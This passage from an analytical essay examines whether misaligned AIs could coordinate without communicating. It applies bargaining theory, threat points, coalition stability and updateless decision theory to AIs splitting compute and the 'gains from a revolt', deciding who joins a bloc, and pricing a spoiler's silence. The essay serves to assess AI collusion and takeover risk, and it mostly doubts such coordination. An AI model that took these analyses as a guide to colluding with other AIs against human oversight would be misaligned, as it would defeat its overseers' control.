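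This seems to be a serious problem for the claim that AIs with different goals could infer an agreement from their similarity alone. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft of Treutlein's report, connected the problem to his doubts about whether such cooperation has practical implications for humans. More capable AIs might model one another much better than humans can, but that wouldn't settle which AI should give up its preferred policy.

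One possible response is to let beliefs and choices adjust to each other gradually. Spohn and colleagues describe belief-revision procedures that can bring players to a shared dependency equilibrium but do not always converge. Even when they do, the result presumably depends on where the players start, and AIs that have never communicated might start in different places.

Treutlein looks for a better starting point in bargaining theory. If one rule for dividing gains is simple and rests on principles that agents with different goals could accept, an AI that adopts it has some reason to expect similar AIs to do the same.

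## Which division would bargaining theory recommend?

The mathematical theory of bargaining goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The paper describes a negotiation using only the set of payoffs that two parties could reach together, including by agreeing on a lottery, and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division from this information.

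Nash meant his solution as a prediction of what two parties would agree on. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a solution can also be treated as a recommendation, like an arbitrator's. AIs that never communicate would need a rule that is both a prediction and a recommendation, because each AI has a reason to follow the recommendation only if it expects the others to follow it too.

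### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two AIs, A and B, can divide 100 units of computing power, and neither gets anything without a deal. A's utility equals the number of units it gets. B's does too, up to 50 units, but B has no use for more. Giving B more than 50 would waste units, so the Pareto-optimal divisions give A at least 50 and B the rest.

Let *a* and *b* be the two AIs' gains, meaning their utility under a deal minus their utility at the disagreement point. Let *a*\* and *b*\* be the largest gains each could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than no deal. The best-known rules are:

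- Nash solution: maximize the product *a* × *b*
- Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: choose the Pareto-optimal division at which *a*/*a*\* = *b*/*b*\*
- egalitarian solution: choose the largest gains at which *a* = *b*
- utilitarian solution: maximize the sum of the utilities

If A gets *x* units, where *x* is at least 50, the product of the gains is *x*(100 − *x*). This is largest when *x* is 50, so the Nash solution gives each AI 50 units, as does the egalitarian solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 66.7 units and B about 33.3, because A could gain up to 100 and B only up to 50, and each must get the same fraction of its maximum, here two-thirds. The utilitarian solution doesn't select a single division, because the utilities add up to 100 at every Pareto-optimal division.

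A does best under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B does best under the Nash solution. If each insists on the rule that favors it, their demands total 116.7 units, but only 100 are available.

### What supports each rule?

Bargaining theorists defend a rule by listing properties that a good rule should have, which they call axioms, and proving that no other rule has them all. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions share three axioms:

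- Pareto optimality: the parties leave no gains unused.
- Symmetry: if the situation is the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that replacing one of Nash's four axioms leads to a different unique solution. The axiom they replaced, which Kıbrıs calls contraction independence, requires that if the parties would choose an outcome from a set of options, they should still choose it after some of the other options are removed. Their replacement, individual monotonicity, requires that a party not end up worse off when new options become available that do not raise the most the other party could get.

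Contraction independence gives B an argument for 50 units. If B's utility kept rising up to 100 units, the situation would be symmetric and each AI would get 50. B's actual limit only rules out utilities above 50 for B, which the AIs would not have chosen anyway, so they should keep the same division. Nash proved his theorem in much the same way. He rescaled the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product gave each party 1, fitted all the possible outcomes inside a larger symmetric set, and used contraction independence to show that the solution for the larger set was also the solution for the original one.

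A can use individual monotonicity to argue for getting 66.7 units. Suppose the AIs at first can choose only among three deals, or a lottery over them: A takes everything, B takes 50 while the rest goes to waste, or they split the units 66.7 to 33.3. The options are symmetric when measured as shares of the most each AI could get, and both rules choose the split. Now suppose the AIs can choose any division. The most each could get is unchanged, but the Nash solution moves to 50 each, so A loses 16.7 units just because more options became available.

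Both arguments seem reasonable, but no rule can satisfy both axioms along with the three that the solutions share. The theorems show what each AI would have to give up, but not which AI should do so.

The egalitarian solution, which Kıbrıs credits to Ehud Kalai, satisfies a stronger version of monotonicity, under which adding options never makes any party worse off. However, it is not scale invariant. If we count each unit as worth 2 to B instead of 1, B's preferences don't change, but equal gains now require A to get 66.7 units. The egalitarian solution can thus support either AI's demand, depending on how we measure B's utility. If we measure each party's gain as a fraction of its maximum, the egalitarian solution becomes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

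The solutions can disagree even without a sudden cutoff like B's at 50. Kıbrıs considers a tariff negotiation in which the European Union's payoff from a tariff *t* is 1 − *t* and a candidate country's is √*t*. The Nash solution is a tariff of 1/3, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are both about 0.38. If the candidate's payoff were *t*, all three would set a tariff of 1/2. The square root makes the candidate more risk-averse, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both favor the less risk-averse party.

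A party can also reject symmetry. Without that axiom, the others allow a weighted Nash solution, which maximizes *a*ᵖ × *b*¹⁻ᵖ, where *p* is A's share of the bargaining power. If *p* is 2/3, A gets 66.7 units. A could therefore accept contraction independence and still make its original demand by claiming to have twice as much bargaining power as B.

### A common weighted sum

Giving the parties' utilities different weights makes the utilitarian solution more flexible. Suppose several parties want a compromise utility function, a single scale for judging outcomes on behalf of all of them. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if this function ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every party does, it must be a weighted sum of their utilities.

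Treutlein proves a related theorem about how cooperators must act. It assumes that each party's total utility is the sum of contributions from each agent's action, and that each contribution is independent of what the other agents do. If all agents maximize the same weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with a positive weight for everyone, the outcome is Pareto-optimal. If two agents use different weights, and the limits of what each agent can achieve form smooth curves, the outcome is not Pareto-optimal.

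His example, adapted from one by Stuart Armstrong, shows why. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. These are not the Alice and Bob of the lopsided dilemma. Each can spend units on Alice's goals or on Bob's. Every unit spent on Alice's goals gives her a utility of 1. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so when one person spends *s* units on them, Bob gets a utility of √(2*s*).

If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If each instead spent 2.5 units on Bob's goals, Alice would still get 10, but Bob would get 4.47 from the same total of 5 units, because the returns diminish separately for each person's spending. They can make a similar gain whenever they spend different amounts on Bob's goals. If both maximize the same weighted sum, they spend equal amounts and avoid this waste.

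Let *w* be the weight on Bob's utility, with a weight of 1 on Alice's. To maximize the weighted sum, each person spends *w*²/2 on Bob's goals, which gives:

- Alice: 15 − *w*²
- Bob: 2*w*

Both do better than they would alone if *w* is between about 1.58 and 2.24. Alice prefers a weight near the bottom of this range and Bob prefers one near the top. The theorem requires them to use the same weight but does not determine which one, so they still have a bargaining problem.

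Adding the utilities with equal weight means setting *w* to 1. Alice then gets 14 and Bob gets 2, which is less than the 3.16 he gets alone. The sum is larger than under no deal, but Bob has no reason to agree. The Nash solution gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84, which corresponds to a *w* of about 1.92.

Weights do not always determine a single division. In the 100-unit example, equal weights leave the AIs indifferent among all the Pareto-optimal divisions. If A's weight is slightly larger, A gets everything, and if B's is slightly larger, each gets 50. No choice of weights selects only the division that gives A 66.7 and B 33.3. Oesterheld finds a similar problem in his example of three people who own cakes of two flavors. A weighted sum assigns each flavor to the person for whom it has the highest weighted value, so barring ties, at least one of the three gets no cake.

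### Putting utilities on a common scale

One way to choose the weights is to normalize everyone's utilities, that is, convert them to a common scale before adding them. The simplest method is range normalization, which sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Oesterheld objects that this can leave someone worse off than they would be without a compromise. If a millionaire and a beggar give equal weight to each other's preferences, the millionaire devotes half of her resources to the beggar's wishes and receives little in return.

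Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, though he acknowledges that one could define this gain in several ways. He considers variance normalization a promising line of research. It adjusts the utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes, which under certain assumptions gives each party the same voting power.

Treutlein rejects variance normalization because it can also make a party worse off. In his example, two players get 0 each without a compromise, and maximizing the normalized sum gives the first player −1 and the second 3. The example is a little unfair, since no outcome gives the first player more than 0 and so it could not gain from any deal.

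But the objection also applies when both parties can gain. If we treat every way of spending Alice's and Bob's resources as equally likely, variance normalization puts a weight of 2.5 on Bob's utility, and Alice gets 8.75 instead of the 10 she gets alone. The table compares this with the other rules:

| Rule | Weight on Bob's utility | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | none | 10 | 3.16 |
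| Plain sum | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Nash | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.92 | 11.30 | 3.85 |
| Range normalization | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Egalitarian | 2.03 | 10.89 | 4.05 |
| Variance normalization | 2.5 | 8.75 | 5 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions almost coincide here, so a dispute over which to use would not always do as much damage as it does in the 100-unit example. The Kalai–Smorodinsky figures use the definition in Kıbrıs's survey, where a party's maximum gain must come from a deal the other would accept. Treutlein's definition allows any possible outcome, which would give Alice 10.96 and Bob 4.02.

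The recommended division also depends on when the agents agree to it. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each choose between sending cake from a machine to themselves and sending 20% more to the other. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Before they know which flavor the machine makes, equal weights are the natural choice. If they then learn that it makes vanilla, those weights give all the cake to the vanilla lover, and the other agent would have done better without a compromise. Oesterheld argues that they should commit to the original weights, because both expect to gain from them at the outset. Treutlein accepts that agents might commit early, but replies that each must still expect to gain given its initial beliefs. Two AIs could therefore follow the same principle and arrive at different divisions if one fixes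 its weights early and the other waits for more information.

### The case for the Nash solution

Treutlein prefers to choose an outcome directly and then derive the weights from it. He suggests that the Nash solution could serve as a focal point, an option that parties expect each other to pick because it stands out. It is simple, it rests on plausible axioms, and economists found it first, which he takes as some evidence that other reasoners would find it too. He also found more than ten times as many papers on Google Scholar for the Nash solution as for its rival, though he admits this may partly reflect its head start and Nash's fame.

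Models of the bargaining process also support the Nash solution. In one, two parties take turns making offers, and talks may break down after each rejection. As the chance of breakdown approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. In another, which Kıbrıs attributes to Eric van Damme, each party names a rule. If the rules conflict, neither party may receive more than its own rule gave it, and they apply both rules again to the outcomes that remain. In the 100-unit example, this lowers A's demand under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from 66.7 to 57.1, then to 53.3, and eventually toward 50, while B's demand under the Nash solution stays at 50. For a large class of rules, naming the Nash solution is the only equilibrium. But A has little reason to accept a procedure that leads to B's preferred division, so it seems the parties would disagree about the procedure instead of the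 rule.

Treutlein also argues that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution handles shared goals badly. Suppose three players divide one unit of surplus, and two of them have the same goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half of the surplus to the shared goal and half to the third player's goal. The Nash solution gives two-thirds to the shared goal, as if each player had received a third.

This may be fair among separate people, but it could cause trouble among AIs. By the same formula, nine copies of one model would get 90% of the surplus for their goal when bargaining with a single instance of another model. The copies would want to count every instance as a player, while the other AI would want to count each goal only once. Even if all the AIs accepted the Nash solution, they would still have to agree on how to count the players.

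Treutlein describes his argument for the Nash solution as informal. It relies on the idea that it is psychologically plausible for similar agents searching for good axioms to find the same ones, rather than on an equilibrium analysis. He does show that the Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium, but so are a great many other agreements.

### Disagreement about the rule

Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for a dispute over which principle should select among mutually beneficial outcomes. They have in mind AI systems that different developers train separately, each to maximize its own measure of what is good for everyone involved. Two such systems may both want a deal and aim for a reasonable compromise, but still fail to coordinate because their measures conflict.

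Their asymmetric version of the concert game shows how this can happen. Suppose going to Bach together gives the first person 4 and the second 1, while going to Stravinsky together gives each of them 2. The utilitarian solution is Bach, because it has the larger total. The egalitarian solution is Stravinsky, because it is better for whoever gets less. The Nash solution is to choose by tossing a coin that both can see, because the expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have the largest product. If one person follows the utilitarian solution and the other follows the egalitarian one, they go to different halls and both get nothing.

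AIs that accept only impartial rules could dismiss some demands as unreasonable. Stastny and colleagues compare an outcome that gives two players 15 and 10 with one that gives them 1 and 11. The second is Pareto-optimal, but no rule that treats the players impartially would prefer it. In symmetric games, accepting only impartial rules would leave the AIs with nothing to dispute, but in asymmetric games several reasonable demands can remain. A's claim to 66.7 units and B's claim to 50 both follow from impartial rules, so neither AI can show by mathematical proof alone that the other is being unfair.

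Even if two AIs agreed on a rule, they could still make conflicting demands. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all measure gains from the disagreement point, and the AIs might have different views of what would happen without a deal.

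## What happens if there is no deal, or if some AIs make their own?

Suppose A and B again have 100 units of computing power to divide, but now each AI's utility equals the number of units it gets, with no limit. If neither gets anything without a deal, they split the units equally. If A could keep 20 units without a deal and B could still keep none, a deal adds 80 units to what they would otherwise have. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all divide that gain equally, so A gets 60 units and B gets 40. (The utilitarian solution ignores the disagreement point.)

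But if A thinks it could keep 20 units on its own and B thinks A could keep none, A expects 60 units and B expects 50.

People who negotiate usually know roughly what happens if the talks fail. Someone selling a house, for example, keeps it. AIs that never communicate have no such talks. Treutlein notes that agents who rely on correlation just choose an action based on what it implies about the others' actions, so it is unclear what would count as the outcome without a compromise. He considers using either a Nash equilibrium or the threat point.

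If the agents' decisions were independent, they would plausibly play a Nash equilibrium. Treutlein usually assumes that the agents contribute independently to each party's utility. In that case, every agent pursues its own goals, and there is only one equilibrium apart from ties. Other games can have several equilibria. In the concert game, both ways of going together are equilibria, so the two people would also disagree about which one is the default.

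### Threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the parties choose their own disagreement point. He assumed that they could discuss the situation and make an enforceable agreement. As *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes the procedure, each party first chooses a threat and then, once both know the threats, demands a level of utility. If some joint plan meets both demands, they carry it out. Otherwise, they carry out their threats. The threat point is the disagreement point that results when neither party could get a better bargain by changing its threat.

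Suppose A and B would have 100 units between them with a deal and 20 each without one. If they split the gain equally, each gets 50. Now suppose A threatens to destroy B's 20 units if talks fail, though A would lose 10 of its own by doing so. A's fallback is then 10 and B's is 0, so the deal adds 90 units, and A gets 55 to B's 45. *Cooperative strategic games* gives the general formula for parties who can transfer a common unit to each other. Each gets half of the largest total they could reach together, plus half the difference between its own fallback and the other's. A threat therefore benefits the party making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more.

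This is the coco value again, and it explains why the neighbor with the sprinkler could claim 3 by threatening to leave the lawn dry. In a similar game in *Cooperative strategic games*, the first player also gets 3 by making such a threat, but her share falls to 2.5 if carrying it out would lower her own payoff by 1.

Threats can also make a deal worse for one party than having no deal and no threats. Treutlein shows this with a game that amounts to a prisoner's dilemma in which B has an extra option, here called sabotage. A's payoff comes first:

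| | B cooperates | B defects | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **A defects** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Sabotage is never B's best move, so mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium. If the AIs measure gains from that equilibrium, the Nash bargaining solution is mutual cooperation, which gives them 4 each. At the threat point, however, B sabotages and A defects, which gives A −3 and B 2. If the AIs measure gains from the threat point, the Nash bargaining solution gives A 2.5 and B 4.75. (Treutlein's figures of 5.5 and 2.75 are the gains over the threat point.) The AIs can reach the 2.5 and 4.75 with a lottery in which A always cooperates and B defects with probability 3/4 and otherwise cooperates. A then gets less on average than the 3 it would get if both defected.

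Correlated reasoning doesn't rule this deal out. Treutlein proves that the deal is a dependency equilibrium, which A can sustain by believing that any departure from it would be a sign that B will commit sabotage.

### Should threats count?

Nash supported the threat point with a model of negotiation and a set of axioms, one of which is that losing options never helps a party. Treutlein finds the axioms plausible, but Nash's proof relies on a separate set of fallback strategies, so it doesn't carry over directly to agents who never bargain. With more than two players, there may also be several threat points.

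A more practical objection is that carrying out a threat would go against B's own interests. Once a deal has failed and A is defecting, B gets 3 from defecting and only 2 from sabotage. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that enforcing threats is much less problematic when the parties play repeatedly and can make contracts. AIs that never communicate have no contracts, though they might have other ways to commit themselves.

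Treutlein also thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and that threats seem even less relevant when nobody can deliver one. He doesn't dismiss threats entirely, because the reasons for using bargaining theory in this setting might also be reasons for taking them seriously. He notes in a footnote that telling extortion from fair trade requires a default outcome to compare with. An AI can't settle on a default just by resolving to ignore extortion, since it needs the default to recognize extortion.

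In the sabotage game, A has good reason to favor the Nash equilibrium as the default, while B has good reason to favor the threat point. A would then expect 4 and B would expect 4.75. No joint plan can provide both payoffs, even though A and B both accept the Nash bargaining solution.

### Leaving the third AI out

If two parties fail to agree, there is no deal, but if there are three, any two can still make a deal without the third. Treutlein therefore says that cooperation through correlated decisions is a coalitional game, in which any group of players can split off and cooperate among themselves.

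An outcome is coalitionally stable if no group of players could get more for every member by splitting off. The core is the set of all such outcomes. Whether a group would do better by splitting off depends on how the other players respond, so different assumptions about their response give different versions of the core.

One of Treutlein's examples has three players, which we can treat as AIs called X, Y and Z. Each divides its effort among the projects open to it, and each AI's payoff is the sum of what it gets from all three:

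| Use of effort | X gets | Y gets | Z gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| X works for itself | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y works for itself | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Z works for itself | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X or Y works for the pair | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| X or Y works for all three | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z works for X and Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If each AI works only for itself, each gets 3. This is the only Nash equilibrium and also the threat point, the outcome if there is no deal. From that threat point, the Nash bargaining solution gives X and Y about 4.33 each and Z about 5.67. X and Y spend two-thirds of their effort on work that benefits all three AIs and the rest on work that benefits just the two of them, while Z keeps working for itself.

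X and Y can do better by working only for the pair, which gives each of them 5 whatever Z does. They would therefore leave Z out, so the Nash solution is unstable. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is unstable for the same reason, and so is the egalitarian solution, which gives each AI 4.6.

Z can't offer X and Y enough to bring it back in. When X or Y switches from working for the pair to working for all three, Z gains 2 and X and Y lose 0.5 each. To make up that loss, Z would have to stop working for itself, which would lose it 3. Including Z is worthwhile only compared with no cooperation at all, and X and Y can cooperate without it. The core is not empty, since giving X and Y 5 each and Z 3 is stable, but Z gets exactly what it would have had alone.

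### Is there always a stable deal?

Treutlein proves that the core is never empty under two conditions. First, the players' utilities must be additively separable, the technical term for his assumption of independent contributions. Second, a group considering leaving must expect the worst response outsiders could make while still pursuing a Pareto-optimal arrangement among themselves. Outsiders may form any groups they like, but they don't harm the leavers just to punish them. This pessimism makes agreements more stable because fewer groups expect to do better by leaving.

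If the leavers instead expect outsiders to play their Nash equilibrium strategies, the core can be empty. In another of Treutlein's examples, X and Y each have a private project that gives 5 to its owner and 5 to Z. Z also gets 5 on its own, so in the Nash equilibrium X and Y get 5 each and Z gets 15. X and Y could instead work on a shared goal, which would give them 8 each and leave Z with 5. Or each could do work that gives 3 to X, 3 to Y and 6 to Z. If both do this, X and Y get 6 each and Z gets 17, which is better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium.

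No agreement among the three is stable. Z won't accept less than 15, because it expects X and Y to go back to their private projects if it leaves. But any plan that gives Z 15 leaves X and Y with at most about 12.7 between them. Since each will insist on at least the 5 it can get alone, neither can get as much as 8. X and Y therefore do better by leaving together.

Z demands 15 because it expects X and Y not to cooperate without it, but they have good reason to do so. Treutlein regards the example as a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. He suggests instead using the best payoff each player could get alone if the others made the worst Pareto-optimal response. Z's fallback then drops from 15 to 5, and an outcome of 8, 8 and 5 becomes stable.

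This disagreement point doesn't make the Nash solution stable, although Treutlein presents it as leading to a stable solution. In the earlier example, the new fallbacks are still 3 each, so the Nash solution still gives X and Y 4.33 and they prefer to leave. His proof guarantees only that some stable outcome is at least as good for everyone as the fallbacks. If the disagreement point is in the core, the Nash solution will be too, but the AIs would first have to agree on a point in the core.

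The assumption about utilities may also fail for AIs on Earth. Treutlein considers agents too far apart to affect one another, but AIs that share data centers can compete for the same chips. Suppose any two of three AIs could seize 100 units of computing power and exclude the third. However the three divide the units, some pair gets at most 66.7 in total and could take all 100 instead. Every agreement therefore gives two of the AIs a reason to abandon it, so the core is empty.

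### Who would belong to the bloc?

Correlated reasoning doesn't single out a bloc of all misaligned AIs, which is what the strongest version of the claim that they would unite predicts. If X and Y reason alike, X's decision to leave Z out is evidence that Y will leave it out too. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* raised the issue informally under the heading "Inclusivity is not always better", and Treutlein warns that agents who can't rely on a stable agreement among everyone would have difficulty finding a coalition. Five AIs could form 26 groups of two or more, and each AI would have to guess which one the others had in mind.

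A smaller bloc could still be strong, since X and Y might be the two most capable systems and have little need for a prototype with hardly any computing power. But the prototype would gain nothing by supporting them, and if their cooperation hurt it, as in the second example, it would have a reason to look for other partners, possibly including humans.

X and Y can ignore Z only if Z can't ruin their plan. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman) calculates what the power to ruin a plan is worth when payoffs are transferable. In one of its games, four players get 1 each unless the first player reduces everyone's payoff to zero. When threats are taken into account, the first player's share is 1.5 and each of the others gets about 0.83. As the number of players grows, the first player's share approaches a quarter of the total. If two players each have this power, their combined share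 approaches about 42%.

A conspiracy might contain many potential spoilers, since any AI that knew about it might be able to expose it. Their bargaining power would depend on how much they would lose from exposure. In Kohlberg and Neyman's model with many players, a spoiler that would lose half as much as the others combined gets only about a sixteenth of the total. If the AIs measured gains from the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody spoils, the spoiler in the four-player game would get 1, like everyone else. An AI that expected 1.5 for its silence could therefore find that its partners had set aside only 1 for it.

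## Would capable AIs reason their way to the same rule?

AIs with different goals could disagree about the bargaining rule, about what happens without a deal, and about who belongs to the group. These disagreements would not matter if capable reasoners all reached the same answer to each question, because they could then act on the answers without discussing them.

### The case for convergence

Capable reasoners agree about many things. Two competent astronomers trained in different countries will predict the same eclipse, because some methods work much better than others. The forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that arbitrarily capable agents will probably converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem. If bargaining is one of those problems, AIs with different goals could find the same rule.

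AIs might settle on the same rule even if it isn't the best one. Suppose two people win a prize if they separately write down the same whole number. Many would write 1, which is no better than 83 but stands out as the smallest positive whole number, and each can expect the other to notice that. The number 1 is a focal point, also called a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a focal point for similar agents.

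People who have studied which bargaining rule to use have not converged on one. Oesterheld favors an impartially weighted sum of utilities, while Treutlein favors the Nash solution. Treutlein objects that normalizing utilities can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal, which suggests that careful reasoning can eliminate some rules. But it may not eliminate all but one, since the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both avoid this problem.

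Another reason to expect agreement is that extreme demands are risky. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that they probably won't be the norm, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand, meaning one that is symmetric in some sense. It adds that evolution tends to favor agents who care about symmetric fairness for its own sake, though AIs may have very different minds from evolved creatures.

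This is a good reason for an AI not to demand 90% of everything, but it doesn't settle a dispute between two fair rules. In the earlier example of 100 units of computing power, of which B can use only 50, the Nash solution gives each AI 50, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3. Suppose each AI gets what it demands if the demands are compatible, and both get nothing otherwise. A is sure to get 50 if it demands 50, so it should demand 66.7 only if it thinks the chance that B will demand 50 is less than 1/4. B is sure to get 33.3 if it demands 33.3, so it should demand 50 only if it thinks the chance that A will demand 66.7 is less than 1/3. If both make the safe demand, A follows the Nash solution, B follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and 16.7 units go to waste.

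### Choosing without knowing one's goals

The AIs might instead make the problem symmetric again by each choosing as if it did not yet know its own goals. They would then all face the same question of which policy is best for an AI that might turn out to have any of those goals. Hofstadter's argument applies to that question because the AIs are interchangeable until they learn their goals.

John Harsanyi used a similar device in ethics. His veil of ignorance, as *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* describes it, gives "you" an equal chance of being each individual and facing that individual's prospects. For AIs, the idea comes from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai invented. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, it recommends the policy that looks best from the agent's prior beliefs, where a policy specifies what to do after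 each possible observation. If an AI treats learning its own goals as one more observation, it should choose its policy as if it hadn't learned them.

In the lopsided dilemma, an AI with an even chance of being Alice or Bob expects half of their combined payoff. If Bob cooperates and Alice defects with probability *q*, the combined payoff is 20 − 8*q*, which is largest when *q* is 0. The AI therefore chooses mutual cooperation and expects a payoff of 10.

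But an AI that knows it is Alice gets only 2 from this policy, less than the 4 she would get if both defected. She has no reason to ignore what she knows about her goals, though Bob, who gets 18, would benefit if she did. If the policy must also give each of them at least 4, the combined payoff is largest when *q* is 0.2. Alice then gets exactly 4 and Bob gets 14.4, so all of the gain over mutual defection goes to Bob.

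Alice might accept the policy if she had bound herself to it before learning who she was. People make such agreements when they buy insurance before knowing who will fall ill. A trained AI may never have had the chance, because training can shape its goals and its ability to make agreements at the same time. Before it had goals, it had no preference about which policy to adopt.

Even AIs willing to choose in this way need the same prior. Mutual cooperation is still the best policy if the chance of being Alice is 60%, but at 70% the best policy is for Alice to defect and Bob to cooperate, which gives her 12 and him nothing. Harsanyi could stipulate equal chances, but each AI would have to estimate how likely it was to end up with one goal instead of another, and *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out that updateless agents are not guaranteed to have identical priors.

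They would also need a common scale for utility. *Geometric UDT*, a forum post about AIs that must learn what humans value, illustrates this with an AI that knows humans want either rainbows or puppies, with each equally likely. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans want rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies. The AI will soon learn which they want, but an updateless AI chooses its policy as if it didn't know.

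If each set of values applies only to the world in which humans hold it, the best policy is to make whatever humans turn out to want, which is worth 95 on average. If each set of values applies equally to what the AI would have done in the other world, always making rainbows is worth 100 on average, while making whatever humans turn out to want is still worth 95 and always making puppies is worth 90. The AI then makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies, just because the rainbow scale goes up to 100 and the puppy scale only goes up to 90.

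The post proposes treating the two possible sets of values as parties to a negotiation and applying the Nash solution. The disagreement point is what the AI would do if it just followed the evidence. This protects the puppy lovers, but the bargaining problem then returns within a single agent. The post uses the Nash solution "mostly out of habit" and allows that others could be considered. One commenter thought the AI should always make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. The method also has trouble when the two goals are exact opposites. No policy can help one without hurting the other, so the product of the gains is zero for every policy that leaves neither worse off. An AI that considered every goal it might have had would encounter many such pairs.

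We also don't know that capable AIs would adopt updateless decision theory. *In defense of open-minded UDT* notes that no known theorem shows the theory is reflectively consistent, meaning roughly that an agent following it would choose to keep following it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* sees no clear pressure toward any theory that recommends cooperating on the basis of correlation alone. Causal decision theorists can often get the same benefits by making commitments, and some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an AI by rewarding it, favor causal behavior.

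### The same theory but a different procedure

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that even if the AIs share a decision theory, they could still have different decision procedures. A decision theory defines the ideal choice. An actual agent must also decide how to model the problem, which evidence about the other agent to focus on, and how to approximate calculations it can't carry out in full.

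The 100-unit example shows how much the model can matter, because two AIs that both favor equal division could still disagree about which units to divide. One might treat all the units as open to negotiation and give A and B 50 each. The other might notice that B can't use more than 50, set aside the other 50 for A, and divide only the units that both can use, which gives A 75 and B 25.

More capable AIs may not all arrive at the same bargaining method, because how well a method works depends on the agents one meets. Suppose two AIs learn from experience how to bargain in A's position. The first has met partners who demanded 50 units only one time in ten, so it expects 60 from demanding 66.7 and learns to make that demand. The second has met partners who demanded 50 six times in ten, so it expects only 26.7 from demanding 66.7 and learns to demand 50 instead. Both have learned the best method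 for the partners they met. The astronomers didn't have this problem, because the moon's motion doesn't depend on how they predict it.

More experience might not lead the two AIs to the same bargaining rule. Their past partners were also learning and may have changed since. Most of those encounters probably had low stakes, perhaps with humans enforcing the rules, so it isn't obvious what they imply about how to divide the gains from a revolt. AIs with different priors could also draw different conclusions from the same record.

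The AIs might also have to bargain before they have finished improving. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out that an AI can be capable enough to enter a high-stakes negotiation without being arbitrarily capable, especially if it has an incentive to commit early.

The case for convergence therefore requires that the AIs have, besides intelligence, similar priors and ways of modeling the problem, or so much shared evidence that differences in these stop mattering. Each AI must also have good reason to think this is true of the others. Similar training could provide much of this. The skeptics' case requires that the remaining differences affect which rule the AIs choose, because two AIs that approximate the same sum in different ways may still get the same answer.

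### Clusters of similar reasoners

Capable AIs might also converge only partially, forming several clusters with different rules. Every AI would reason competently, but similarity would let it predict only the members of its own cluster. With four equally common clusters, two AIs picked at random would use the same rule only about a quarter of the time.

Treutlein models partial similarity in much this way. He divides agents into those who use an equivalent decision procedure and those who choose independently of them, and treats a vague sense of similarity as uncertainty about which group another agent belongs to. In his model, this uncertainty has the same effect as believing that there are fewer potential partners with other goals, and it can quickly shrink the gains from cooperation. In an example where spending on each goal has square-root returns, the gains are roughly proportional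 to the square of the probability that another agent is in the first group, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly.

If clusters follow model families, the AIs that predict each other best may also share the same goals. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. His argument concerns Oesterheld's proposal for cooperation across the universe, and he thinks it applies to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

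One of Treutlein's examples shows why this matters. An agent can compromise, which produces 2 for its own goal and 2 for a rival goal, or it can produce 3 for its own goal and nothing for the other. There are ten other agents, each equally likely to have either goal, and agents with the same goal always act alike. Let *r* be the probability that a rival compromises if the agent does, and *s* the probability that it compromises if the agent doesn't. The agent's expected payoffs are:

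- compromising: 12 + 10*r*
- not compromising: 18 + 10*s*

If everyone's choices match, *r* is 1 and *s* is 0, so compromising is better by 22 to 18. In general, compromising is better only if *r* exceeds *s* by more than 0.6. When the agent compromises, all those who share its goal do so too, and the goal loses 6. That loss outweighs the gain unless the agent's choice is strong evidence about what its rivals will do. An agent closely correlated with its allies but only weakly with its rivals should therefore not compromise.

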